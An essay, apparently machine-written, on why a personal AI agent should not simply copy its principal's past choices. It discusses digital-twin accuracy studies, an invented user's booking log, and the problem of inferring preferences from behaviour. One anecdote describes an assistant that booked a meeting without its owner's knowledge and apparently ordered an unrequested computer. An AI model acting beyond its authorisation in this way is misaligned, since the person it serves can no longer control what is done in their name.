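# Why a person's past choices do not settle how an AI should act for them

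## Surrogate agents and the idea of copying a person's choices

A surrogate agent is an AI system that acts on behalf of one person, called its principal. It may answer the principal's email, book their travel or do their shopping. Nobody can give instructions for every case in advance, so the agent needs a way to decide what to do when it has no instructions, and the principal's past choices are an obvious guide. Email accounts, calendars and order histories already record thousands of these choices, and software can learn from them to predict the next one.

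Copying a person's choices is convenient, and behavioural matching makes it the standard for acting on their behalf. On this view, an agent acts rightly for its principal when it chooses as the principal has chosen or would choose. The standard is attractive, and some developers and researchers more or less take it for granted, but it may not always tell an agent what to do.

### Agents who act for clients

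Philosophers were comparing computer programs with human agents well before current AI products existed. In *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, Johnson and Powers (2009) criticized the debate in computer ethics over whether a machine could ever be a moral agent, because it assumed an agent with a first-person point of view who pursues personal desires within the limits of morality. But some people, such as stockbrokers, lawyers and performers' managers, act in a role for someone else. They pursue the client's desires and interests, and their own interest as agents lies in filling the role. On this view, a program can have a similar relationship to its user whether or not it is intelligent or conscious.

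A computer agent resembles a human agent, such as a broker, in several ways. A client authorises a broker to do a range of things for the client's benefit, and a user runs a program for much the same purpose. Both client and user supply information and expect the agent to stay within certain constraints. The differences are mostly institutional. A client can sue a broker who falls below a standard of diligence or exceeds the authority given, which led Johnson and Powers to suggest that computer agents need standards of diligence and authority too, perhaps before anyone puts them into operation. They also stressed that an agent can act properly for someone only if it has accurate information relevant to its duties. A human agent is often responsible for gathering and updating that information, whereas the adequacy of a computer agent's information depends on the program and the person it serves.

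These standards do not include matching what the client would have done. A lawyer can be diligent and stay within instructions while handling a case quite differently from the way the client would have, and that difference is a large part of what the client is paying for. Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues (2025), in *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?*, similarly describe a good human personal assistant as someone who takes the right action at the right time and perhaps helps the employer make better-informed decisions. An argument for behavioural matching therefore needs a basis other than the ordinary idea of acting for a client.

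### Personal agents in 2026

The comparison was mostly of theoretical interest until 2026, when several large companies released agents that work through their users' own accounts. Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts* reports that Meta launched Muse on 8 September. When the agent reached Britain in November, The Week's *Muse* put its downloads in the United States and Canada at 11 million. Muse asks for access to a user's email and calendar, and also needs access to their address book, bank account and credit card to work at full capacity. Instinct, a rival from a startup of the same name, keeps notes on its conversations so that a user's preferences carry over from one task to the next.

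These agents can act only within limits. According to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), Muse needs the user's approval for every purchase. For other tasks, the user may let Muse act without asking each time and may set how long that permission lasts. Within that permission, the agent has to decide the details itself, so a standard for deciding them well becomes important.

On 29 September, OpenAI introduced agents called dots, which can connect to more than 4,000 apps. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* reports the company's promise that dots present their work "the way you would do it, sometimes before you even think to ask." This is advertising copy, and it concerns how the work looks more than the decisions behind it, but it still presents likeness to the user as a mark of quality.

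Bill Nguyen, an entrepreneur who has sold several companies to Apple, built an assistant from several companies' models. "I asked it to be me," he told Semafor. He gave it his Slack messages, calendars, call logs, location history, and voice, along with the change logs from his computer. It has permission to email people on his behalf, and it set up a meeting with a prominent expert without his knowledge. When a high-end desktop computer he had not ordered arrived at his office, he strongly suspected that the assistant had ordered it. Most mornings he follows an agenda the assistant has written.

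Nguyen had always thought of time as his most valuable resource, but the assistant shifted to protecting his attention instead, and he came to agree with it. A system that reproduced his earlier priorities would presumably have kept saving him time. This account comes largely from Nguyen himself, who was also pitching a startup to the reporter. It is weak evidence about how well such assistants work, but it does show someone asking for a copy of himself and then welcoming an assistant that departed from his priorities.

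Other people have built AI versions of themselves for narrower purposes. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, trained an agent on his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications, at first to help with drafts. He later let it talk to Circle's employees, who number more than 1,000, as The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) reports.

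Researchers disagree about whether such systems should act at all. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) distinguish personalised agents, tools customised for a user, from personal agents, which replicate the user's voice, reasoning and identity in conversation. *From Role to Person* (2026) accepts a likeness that stands in for an absent person but holds that it should never impersonate them or take actions on their behalf. Nguyen's assistant does both. The term "clone" covers any AI system trained or prompted to choose as a particular person chooses, whatever its makers permit it to do.

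### Records, policies and cloning

A behavioural record is a log of situations and the choice the person made in each. A situation might be an email from a landlord at nine in the evening, and the choice to leave it until morning. Real logs tend to be sparse. In *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate mobile phones, each log entry gives a time, a location and an action. Each simulated user also has a profile of preferences, habits and constraints, which is hidden from the agent, so the agent has to infer the preferences from the log. *KnowU-Bench* thus treats the log as evidence of preferences that exist separately from it. The entries do not include the reason for an action or whether the user was later glad of it.

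A policy is a rule that takes a situation s and returns a choice c, or a probability π(c | s) for each available choice. *In-Browser Agents for Search Assistance* (2026) describes a small working example, a browser extension that logs what one user does during a search session. The extension uses the user's current state, such as viewing a page of results or reading a document, to compute a probability for each possible next action.

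Behavioural cloning fits a policy to the record and then lets the system act on it. The usual way to fit is by maximum likelihood: among the policies available, choose the one that gives the highest total to

log π(c₁ | s₁) + log π(c₂ | s₂) + … + log π(cₙ | sₙ).

Suppose a log contains the same situation four times, and the person booked a train three times and hired a car once. If the policy gives the train probability p, the sum of the log probabilities is 3 log p + log(1 − p), which is greatest at p = 3/4, so the fitted policy chooses the train with the same frequency as the person did.

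Even with the same fitted policy, an agent that always takes the most likely option will book the train every time, while one that draws at random in proportion to the probabilities will hire a car about one time in four. The fit gives no reason to prefer either. Somebody has to decide whether the car was a considered exception, a whim or a mistake before the agent can treat the fourth trip sensibly.

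### Matching as a method and as a standard

Matching a person's choices can be how a surrogate agent learns, or it can be the test of whether the agent has acted rightly.

*Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses it both as a training objective and as a standard for the agent's conduct. Its "avatars" are persistent personal agents that represent a user across tasks and over time. The paper proposes training them to maximise the expected log-probability of the user's behaviour given the context and a learned representation of the user, with a cap on how inconsistent that representation can be across contexts. Without the cap and the representation, this objective is the sum given above. The standard for conduct is that an avatar "must make decisions as the user would".

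A developer can clone a person's choices without making them the standard for judging the agent, or do the reverse. Cloning may just be an easy way to get a competent first version, which the developer then corrects by other means. The browser extension already does this. When a user accepts or discards a suggestion, the extension makes that suggestion more or less likely in future. A user who discards a suggestion is judging something the agent did, which is a different kind of evidence from another example of the user's own behaviour. A developer could also write an agent's rules entirely by hand and still judge it by whether it chose as its principal would.

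Matching a person's choices can often produce useful systems. Using it as the standard for an agent's actions requires a further, disputed claim, that acting rightly consists in acting as the principal would. Wu and colleagues do not hold to this standard throughout. They observe that a user's behaviour may be inconsistent, and they conclude that progress should be measured by which decisions people can reliably delegate and how much effort it takes to get outcomes they endorse. An agent might do exactly what the user would have done, and the user might still wish it had acted differently. This would be a success by the matching standard but a failure if agents are judged by whether users endorse what they do.

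The same gap exists at work, where *Work Agents* (2026) distinguishes professional competence, meaning the quality of the work, from personal fidelity, meaning whose judgement a system represents. Two analysts can draw different conclusions from the same records because they make different assumptions or accept different trade-offs. A manager who wants to know what a particular analyst would conclude needs fidelity. If the manager only wants a sound conclusion, fidelity to that analyst is useful only to the extent that the analyst's judgement is good.

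### When one record fits several rules

Underdetermination means that several incompatible rules for acting fit the same evidence equally well, which can happen with just four calendar entries.

| Invitation | What the person did | Policy A: accept mornings only | Policy B: accept colleagues only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00, from a colleague | Accepted | Accept | Accept |
| Tuesday, 10:00, from a colleague | Accepted | Accept | Accept |
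| Wednesday, 15:00, from a supplier | Declined | Decline | Decline |
| Thursday, 16:00, from a supplier | Declined | Decline | Decline |
| Friday, 15:00, from a colleague | Not yet decided | Decline | Accept |

Both policies match every logged choice, so the likelihood of the record can't be used to choose between them. They give opposite answers on Friday, when the agent has to send a single reply.

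The number of surviving policies grows quickly with the number of cases a log leaves open. Ten yes-or-no features of a situation distinguish 1,024 kinds of case. If each case calls for a yes or a no, a log that covers 1,000 of them leaves 24 open, and 2²⁴ policies, nearly 17 million, agree with the whole log. Most of these are absurd, and any practical learning method will pass over them for something simpler. That is usually reasonable, but the preference for simplicity comes from the method, not from the person's choices, and it does little to decide between policies A and B, which are about equally simple.

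Information retrieval has a similar problem. *Behind the Prompt* (Dastidar, 2026) examined 370,000 posts by 47,000 AI agents on a social platform built for them and found that nobody could tell from an individual action whether the agent had acted autonomously or at its operator's direction, because a hidden instruction could have produced the same output. The parallel is loose, since people do not follow hidden instructions in that sense, but they do act for reasons that a log of their actions leaves out.

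More data would resolve the calendar case, since the person's own reply on Friday would rule out one of the two policies. More data would not help in the same way with deciding between "do what this person does" and "do what this person does, except where they slip". If an entry looks odd, an agent following the first rule would copy it, while an agent following the second would correct it as a slip. Unless something marks the slips, both rules fit whatever the person does next.

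### Mara's log

It helps to have one set of facts to hold fixed. Mara is an invented user whose surrogate agent starts from this record:

- 12 flight bookings
- 30 evenings, with 20 late takeaway orders
- 50 emails, of which she answered 20
- 30 short work trips
- 9 written apologies

### Why copying appeals

A developer who builds a system to copy a person's choices does not need a theory of value. The sum that behavioural cloning maximises contains only situations and choices. Nobody has to decide whether a cheap flight is better than a convenient one, or how much a quiet evening is worth, because the person has already made those trade-offs and the system only has to learn them. This is a considerable advantage for a company with millions of users who disagree about such things.

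An agent that copies its user's choices also takes people as they are. Kuilman and colleagues discuss an alternative, an agent that works from an idealised version of its user with more knowledge and more time to think. Such an agent might get better results, but its user would find it harder to follow and so harder to correct. They might accept a bad outcome on the assumption that the machine knew better. An agent that acts on current preferences needs less explanation. The choice is also a moral one, since a company that improves on its users' wishes has to decide what counts as an improvement. But Kuilman and colleagues also note that a copy may miss changes in what a person wants, or keep them stuck in routines that serve them badly.

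A developer can also score how well a system copies a person's choices by holding back part of the record, asking the system to predict the missing choices, and counting how many it gets right. *Work Agents* recommends a test of this kind for a system meant to represent a particular professional, using cases the system has not seen in which that person made or assessed a decision from comparable information. The resulting match rate is easy to calculate and to compare across versions of a system. It is hard to think of an equally simple measure of how well an agent has served the person it acts for.

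## How closely clones match people, and what a match score measures

Most of the evidence on match rates comes from social scientists, who build clones, usually called digital twins, of survey respondents to try out questionnaires and experiments without recruiting people each time. Digital twins answer questions rather than take actions such as booking flights, so the results apply only indirectly to surrogate agents. But the studies cover thousands of people, and researchers can check each clone's answers against the real person's.

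### Building a clone and testing it

The usual method is to put a lot of material about one person into a language model's prompt and, without any further training, tell the model to answer new questions as that person would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used interviews. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 adults in the United States for about two hours each, starting with their life story and moving on to their views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, took a personality test, and played games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

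The test is fair only if the prompt does not already contain the answers. Park and colleagues dropped 27 survey items that overlapped with interview questions. When a clone was given survey answers, they removed the ones it had to predict. On the survey, a clone's answer counted as a match only if it was identical to the person's.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used only questionnaires, asking 2,058 people 500 questions. The model received each person's answers on demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences, then predicted their answers to 88 other questions from classic experiments on biased judgement and a study of shopping decisions. Participants answered those 88 questions again in a final round.

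The scoring in *Twin-2K-500* is more lenient. A yes-or-no answer must match exactly, but a near miss on a numerical scale gets most of the credit. If the person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the clone chose 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. On this measure the clones averaged 71.7%, while random answers scored 59.2%.

### Dividing by people's own consistency

People do not always give the same answer twice, so a raw score of 71.7% is hard to judge. Researchers therefore divide it by test-retest accuracy, the score that people get when their own later answers serve as the prediction. In *Twin-2K-500* this was 81.7%, which gives

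71.7 / 81.7 ≈ 0.88.

The clones were thus about 88% as accurate as the people themselves. The first version of Park and colleagues' study reported 85% for interview-based clones on the General Social Survey. In the revised version, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, these clones match 69.4% of people's answers and people match 79.5% of their own, so the clones are about 87% as accurate. Clones given both the interview and the survey answers match 72.8%, or about 92% of the people's own rate.

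These ratios overstate how well the clones do, because a predictor that knows nothing about the person also scores high. Random answers in *Twin-2K-500* score 72% after normalisation. On the General Social Survey, giving everybody the sample's most common answer matches 59.3% of the time, or 75% after normalisation. From that baseline, the interview-based clones covered half the distance to people's own consistency, and the clones with both kinds of material covered two thirds. This is real progress, but "92% as accurate as the person" makes the clones sound closer to copies than they are.

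### What the other 18% might be

Dividing by 81.7% implies that no clone could be expected to get the remaining 18% right. Whether that is true depends on why people's answers changed, which also affects how a surrogate agent should act.

The variation in a person's answers might be noise. Suppose a person answers yes to a question nine times in ten, with no pattern to the exceptions. Two of their answers will agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A clone that always says yes will match 90% of the time, for a normalised score of 0.9 / 0.82, or about 110%. So a clone can match a person's answers more often than the person does on a retest, and an agent acting for this person should probably say yes every time.

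If the person has changed their mind, the agent should follow the newer answer, so a clone that reproduced every earlier answer would be out of date on those questions. The person may also have misread a question or made an arithmetic mistake the first time. The agent should then give the corrected answer, but doing so would lower its match score, because Toubia and colleagues treat the earlier answers as the truth.

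For survey attitudes, noise seems the most likely explanation. Park and colleagues point out that two weeks is a short time for most attitudes to change. They also found that people tended to be least consistent on items that other researchers had already found unreliable. Mistakes probably play a larger part in *Twin-2K-500*, because several of its tasks have an answer that standard theory counts as correct.

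The 82% that people repeat can also include mistakes. In one task, people guess a series of outcomes, and the best strategy is to bet on the likelier outcome every time, but only about 30% did so. Someone who makes the same mistake in both rounds counts as perfectly consistent, and a clone gets full credit for reproducing it.

### How far the average person gets a clone

A predictor can match many of a person's choices with little information about them. Mara answered 20 of her 50 emails, so an agent that never replies to anyone would match 60% of her record. Similarly, predicting the average person's choice for everyone can match many choices across a population.

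Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested how much information about a person improves their clone. They invited people from *Twin-2K-500* to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job, and asked each person's clone the same questions. Clones with a person's full record of more than 500 answers scored 74.8%. Clones with only 14 demographic facts scored 74.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant, and a model with no information about the person scored 73.4%.

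| Basis of the prediction | Park and colleagues: General Social Survey, exact matches | Toubia and colleagues: classic experiments and shopping, near misses count | Peng and colleagues: new studies, near misses count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 59.2% | 62.9% |
| Most common answer | 59.3% | – | – |
| Model with no personal information | – | – | 73.4% |
| Demographic facts only | 60.4% | – | 74.6% |
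| Fullest record | 72.8% | 71.7% | 74.8% |
| The person's own later answers | 79.5% | 81.7% | – |

The full record did help the clones reflect how people differ from one another. Peng and colleagues also measured the correlation between people's answers and their clones' answers, which is 1 if the clones track these differences perfectly and 0 if they do not track them at all. The correlation averaged 0.20 with the full record and about 0.15 with demographics alone.

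Correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. For example, two people rate their sense of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Clones that know only their demographics might predict 3 for both, and clones with the full record might predict 3 and 5. Both sets of predictions are off by one point on average, but only the second gets the order right. The order helps a company decide whom to send an advertisement, but a surrogate agent has only one principal and needs to predict what that person would choose.

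Averages can hide the same weakness in personality tests. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four older models the Facebook posts of 125 people and asked them to fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person would. On openness to experience, GPT-4 was off by an average of 0.50 on a five-point scale, better than the 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the general population. But two smaller models that saw no posts did slightly better, at 0.47. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of people and 1.1 for the least open quarter. People with unusual traits have the most to gain from an agent of their own, but these clones were often least accurate for them.

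Clones can even reproduce an experiment's average effect while predicting almost nothing about how individuals differ. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, reanalysed 12 comparisons from *Twin-2K-500*. One was the framing problem, in which people take more risks when a question describes the same outcomes as losses instead of gains. The effect was 0.76 standard deviations in people and 0.94 in their clones. But among people who saw the same version of the question, the correlation between person and clone was 0.003, so clones matched their own person about as well as they would have matched anyone else in that group. The median correlation across the 12 comparisons was 0.028.

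Wang and colleagues asked whether clones could replace some of the people in a study, which they call statistical substitutability. If clones' predictions have a correlation of ρ with people's answers, adding them can reduce the variance of an estimated average by at most about ρ². The highest correlation in the 12 comparisons was 0.26, which allows a reduction of less than 7%. That is too small to make up the shortfall in a study that recruited 90% of its intended participants.

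### Errors that lean the same way

When a clone misses what is particular to a person, its answers tend to reflect the underlying model, which is the same for everyone. Peng and colleagues describe five distortions that fit this pattern, including reduced variation and stereotyping. The clones varied less than people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and clones with a full record gave answers closer to those of demographic clones than to those of the people themselves. The clones were also more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics. However, Park and colleagues' best clones showed gaps by income and education no larger than the gaps in people's own consistency.

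The remaining distortions concern the content of the answers. The clones were more trusting of other people than their human counterparts were, more accepting of algorithms in hiring, and less bothered by targeted advertising. They were also more rational than people. In a study of context effects, people, but not their clones, showed the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular.

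Random errors would differ from one user to the next, but an agent with these tendencies might accept ad tracking for many people who mind it.

### Newer models and more relevant records

Better models have so far improved the match less than one might expect. Peng and colleagues repeated their studies with other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none significantly outperformed GPT-4.1. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, ran the *Twin-2K-500* tasks on more recent models, which scored between 67.8% and 72.0%, compared with the original 71.7%. Most correlations for individual items were below 0.30. The models differed more in how many of 16 known human biases they reproduced, from 5 to 11.

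The clones' accuracy seems to be limited partly by the personal data they are given. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning model on the same data, along with up to 650 other people's answers to the question it had to predict. The correlation between its predictions and people's answers was still below 0.29. A person's answers to more than 500 questions, chosen from decades of social science, apparently contain only a modest amount of information about what that person will say in a new situation.

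Records help more when they closely resemble the new question. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) used data from 301 young smokers who were trying or planning to quit, each of whom had rated ten messages of advice. Clones that saw a personal profile and seven of the ratings predicted the exact value of each remaining rating 45% to 49% of the time, depending on the question. Models without those past ratings were right at most 39% of the time, even with the full profile. Much of a surrogate agent's work is repetitive in this way, so its match rate on routine tasks could well be higher than the survey results suggest.

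In Park and colleagues' revised study, clones given only demographic facts agreed more often with a generic simulation than with the person they represented. Adding interviews and survey answers reversed this, and the clones then agreed with their own person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64%. These clones do capture something specific to the individual, at least on social attitudes.

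### Whether good prediction means a clone has captured someone's values

A defender of behavioural matching could build on that last result. They could argue that a clone that predicts a person's answers about politics, religion, family and work is unlikely to have done so by luck. People judge how well a friend knows them in much the same way. The clone has probably captured what the person cares about. If so, its choices should also be trustworthy in untested cases.

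Park and colleagues' money games are a fairly direct test. In one, the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum to share with another player. Choices like this should depend heavily on how much someone values fairness or other people's welfare, and participants made them consistently, with a correlation of 0.90 between their first and second attempts.

The clones predicted people's choices poorly. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average error was between 0.27 and 0.29, while predicting the sample average for everyone gave 0.28 and using people's own repeat choices gave 0.21. Clones given two hours of a person's life story did no better than clones given a few demographic facts. A model that the researchers trained on other participants' choices reached 0.24, but it did so by predicting the same answer for nearly everyone.

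Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how those values affect behaviour when money or reputation is involved. The clones might then have captured people's professed values after all, but the argument would still fail, because good prediction in one area would be a poor guide to choices in another.

A clone can also predict a person's answer without having captured their values. Park and colleagues found that the interviews contained an explicit answer to about one survey item in ten, and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work, and a model can infer that without any information about what the student cares about. Success across many topics is good evidence that a clone has a lot of information about a person. To show that it had captured their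 values, researchers would need to test it on choices where facts, habits and the average answer would all lead to the wrong prediction.

### Predicting a choice and making it

Even a perfect prediction of a person's choice would not settle how a surrogate agent should act for them. One of the tasks in *Twin-2K-500* offers a vaccine that carries a 5% chance of death but prevents a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their clones did. Zhang and Ma tested other models, and every refusal rate they report is below 10%.

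The clones did not match most of the people who refused. Those people could have had different reasons for refusing. They might have misjudged the risks, thought they were unlikely to catch the flu, or believed that dying from a treatment they chose is worse than dying from a disease. An agent should probably correct the first reason and respect the last, but a higher match rate would not help it tell them apart.

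This hardly matters to social scientists, because they want to know what people will do. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) accordingly counts a person's gaps in knowledge and irrationality among the things a good twin should reproduce. Toubia and colleagues leave open whether twins should reproduce these or be "improved" humans. Peng and colleagues think twins may be more promising as well-informed advisers than as carbon copies.

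A match rate also counts every choice equally. An agent that matches 95% of Mara's decisions might make all its mistakes on trivial purchases, or on the few messages that could end a friendship.

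## Why choices alone do not separate mistakes from preferences

The vaccine refusals in *Twin-2K-500* could be mistakes or considered choices, and the record looks the same either way. Any record of choices reflects both people's preferences and their mistakes, and no amount of such data can separate the two without further assumptions.

### How choices go wrong

Someone who drives to a shop, unaware that it closed last month, is acting sensibly on a false belief. An agent should pursue that person's goal without relying on the false belief.

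People also fail to notice things, because finding out takes effort and it can be reasonable not to bother. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe models in which people first decide how much to learn about their options, given the effort involved, and then choose based on what they have noticed. An AI agent that can compare fifty fares in a second needs almost no effort to do so, so it has little reason to repeat a choice that someone made to avoid that effort.

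In a miscalculation, the person has the right facts but gets the sum wrong, perhaps by comparing a weekly price with a monthly one. The agent should redo the sum.

Lack of skill is less straightforward, because the choice may have been correct for the person who made it. Someone who haggles badly may be right to accept the first offer, but an agent that haggles well should not copy that choice.

In these cases, the person does not act against their own judgement at the time, as they would in a weak-willed choice. The errors are also the person's own, rather than wrong cues that a clone might pick up during training.

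### Mara's flights

Mara's log contains 12 flight bookings. Each time, airlines A and B both flew the route at about the same hour, and she booked A for £30 more, or £360 extra in total. She may like A. She may believe, wrongly, that only A's fare includes a checked bag. Or she may have first booked A for no particular reason and kept booking it out of habit.

Suppose that flying with A is worth an extra l pounds to her, that a bag is worth v pounds, and that she thinks B includes a bag with probability p. If she compares the two fares, she books A when

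l + (1 − p)v > 30.

If she likes A and knows about B's bag, l might be 40 and p might be 1, which makes the left side 40. If she has no liking for A but wants a bag and is sure that B has none, l might be 0, v 50 and p 0, which makes the left side 50. Either way she books A 12 times out of 12. If she books from habit, she never makes the comparison and the formula does not apply.

Now the agent reads B's terms and learns that its fare includes a bag. With p = 1, the condition for booking A becomes l > 30, and the three explanations lead to different advice.

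| Explanation | Why she booked A | What the agent should do now |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Flying with A is worth £40 more to her | Keep booking A |
| False belief | She wanted a bag and thought B had none | Book B and save her £30 |
| Habit | She never compared them | Probably book B, but the log does not show which she would prefer |

A clone trained on the log books A in all three cases.

More bookings would help only if they differed in ways that separated the possible explanations. Suppose A's extra charge varied, and Mara switched to B whenever it went above £45. The agent could then infer that l + (1 − p)v is about 45, but not how much of that is liking and how much is the imagined difference in baggage. Trips without a bag would be more useful, because v would be zero. If she booked B on those trips at the usual £30 difference, a strong liking for A could not explain her earlier choices.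 If she still booked A, the agent could discard the false belief about bags as the explanation, but it would still have to decide between liking and habit. Even very large price differences might not settle that, since a person who always books A out of habit behaves just like a person who would pay anything to fly with A.

### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They describe a person with two components. The reward R gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how well it serves the person's goals. The planner p turns the reward into behaviour, and it includes all of the person's rationality, biases and errors. Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy π, which gives the person's action in every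 situation:

p(R) = π.

An observer sees only a person's choices (π) and has to infer both what the person wants (R) and how they turn those wants into choices (p). Different pairs of p and R can produce the same π, just as different pairs of numbers can multiply to 12.

Three very different pairs produce Mara's bookings. Let R be 1 for the airline she actually books and 0 for the other.

| Planner | Reward for A | Reward for B | Booking |
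|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: take the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | A |
| Anti-rational: take the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | A |
| Fixed habit: book A whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | A |

Negating both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged, whatever the planner and reward are. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R). Applying it to the negative reward therefore gives −p(−R) = p(R) = π, which is the original policy. The habit planner ignores the reward, so it produces Mara's observed behaviour when paired with any reward. Observing her behaviour therefore cannot rule out any goal she might have.

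If she chooses rationally, the agent should keep booking A. If she is anti-rational, she has been getting the airline she wants least, and the agent should book B. If the reward is zero, it doesn't matter what the agent does.

Behavioural matching in effect adopts the rational pair, which treats Mara as fully rational and assigns a reward of 1 to whatever she did. On that assumption, she has never made a mistake and copying her is always right.

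### Why more data and simpler explanations do not help

Armstrong and Mindermann start by giving the observer far more than any real agent would have, namely perfect knowledge of the person's policy. The observer can already predict what Mara would do in every situation, so watching her for longer adds nothing. In terms of probability, each of the three pairs assigns the same probability to any data about her choices. Bayes' rule then gives, for any two of them,

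P(pair 1 | data) / P(pair 2 | data) = P(pair 1) / P(pair 2).

However much data comes in, the relative odds of the two pairs stay where they were before the observer saw anything.

The perfect policy would settle one of the questions about Mara's flights, because it includes what she would do after learning about B's bag. A switch to B would point to the false belief. But if she stayed with A, liking, habit and the anti-rational reading would all remain possible.

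Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy an agent follows, some reward fits the person's behaviour and makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, and an agent could do the same. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Their argument against this remedy goes as follows:

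1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can get the policy by applying one to the other, which takes very little extra code. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Each of the three pairs above takes only a few lines to construct from the policy. For the habit, the program states the policy and adds a reward of zero. All three are therefore about as simple as a pair can be.
3. A sensible account of a person needs more. It has to specify which of their choices are errors and how large the errors are. In one experiment, irrelevant digits influenced what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine, and a full account would have to include such details.
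4. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the three crude pairs over the sensible one.

The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples and by noting that philosophers and economists have long failed to find a simple theory of human rationality. However, the problem with minus signs does not depend on this conjecture. Reversing the signs of a planner and a reward adds almost nothing to a program's length, so simplicity cannot distinguish a sensible account from its exact opposite. Counting running time as well as length does not help either.

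People nevertheless judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They argue that nobody could learn these "normative assumptions" from observed behaviour alone. The assumptions are not uniform, though. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, some people who heard an argument changed their minds about which of two choices was rational.

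An agent built on a language model presumably absorbs many such assumptions from human writing, and would dismiss the idea that Mara is trying to fly with the airline she likes least. These assumptions rule out absurd explanations, but they don't settle whether she chooses an airline out of liking, false belief or habit, because all three are ordinary.

Opposite goals can also explain the same choice without either explanation being absurd. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want to win the money and think her cards probably put her ahead. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and think his confidence suggests that he is ahead. In both cases, she acts rationally on her estimate of Bob's hand.

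### Copying the policy without the goals

A developer could reply that none of this matters for a clone, because all the pairs produce the same policy and the policy is all a clone needs.

This reply is a good one when the agent faces the same choices as the person, with the same information and abilities. An agent that copies Mara does well if her reasons were good, even without knowing them, and if they were bad, it wastes £30 that she would have wasted anyway. Skalse and Abate (2024) make a similar point in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. When a program infers someone's goals only to imitate them, the inferred goals can be wrong as long as they help with the imitation.

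The reply fails once the agent knows something that the person did not. A policy gives a choice for each situation, and what Mara knew was part of her situation. If she had the false belief, the log records what she does when A costs £30 more and she thinks B has no bag. The agent has to act when A costs £30 more and it knows that B includes one. It could treat the two situations as the same, because the flights and fares are the same, and book A, or it could treat them as different and predict what Mara would do if she knew, which depends on why she booked A before. The log does not determine which of these counts as copying her.

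An agent will often be in this position, since people use agents partly to find things out. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) consider AI systems with fiduciary duties, the legal duties of loyalty and care that a lawyer or trustee owes a client. They point out that people may want a fiduciary when they cannot act in their own best interest. They therefore advise against training such a system's policy directly on human behaviour, even though some researchers have got better results that way.

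Economists have a similar difficulty when they predict the effect of a new policy. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, with little variation over time, so a summary of past purchases would show little about what drivers would do if the tax fell. Rawat and Rust describe how one group of economists estimated what Danish drivers wanted from their cars and then calculated what drivers would buy under other taxes. The economists could estimate those preferences only by making assumptions about how drivers choose.

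### Assuming that people are roughly rational

A second reply is that assumptions are needed, but modest ones are enough. Perhaps an agent could start by assuming that people are not anti-rational and usually choose what is better for them, with some errors, and then learn the rest.

Even perfectly rational choices leave some ambiguity about the reward behind them. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward from behaviour, and one of the field's founding papers, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), showed that many rewards can make the same policy optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the extreme case, in which the reward is zero everywhere and every policy is optimal. A more realistic case would arise if Mara had been right that only A included a bag. A reward for flying with A and a reward for having a bag would then both make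 A the best choice. If B began to include bags too, only the reward for flying with A would still favour A over B.

Most current methods allow for errors. A common assumption, called Boltzmann rationality, is that a person takes action a in situation s with probability

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)),

where Q(s, a) is the total value the person can expect after taking the action, the sum runs over all the available actions a′, and β is higher for people who make fewer errors. Better options are more likely, but every option has some chance. The assumption makes choice frequencies informative. If someone takes the train three times out of four and a car once, the train must be better for them by log 3, or about 1.1, divided by β.

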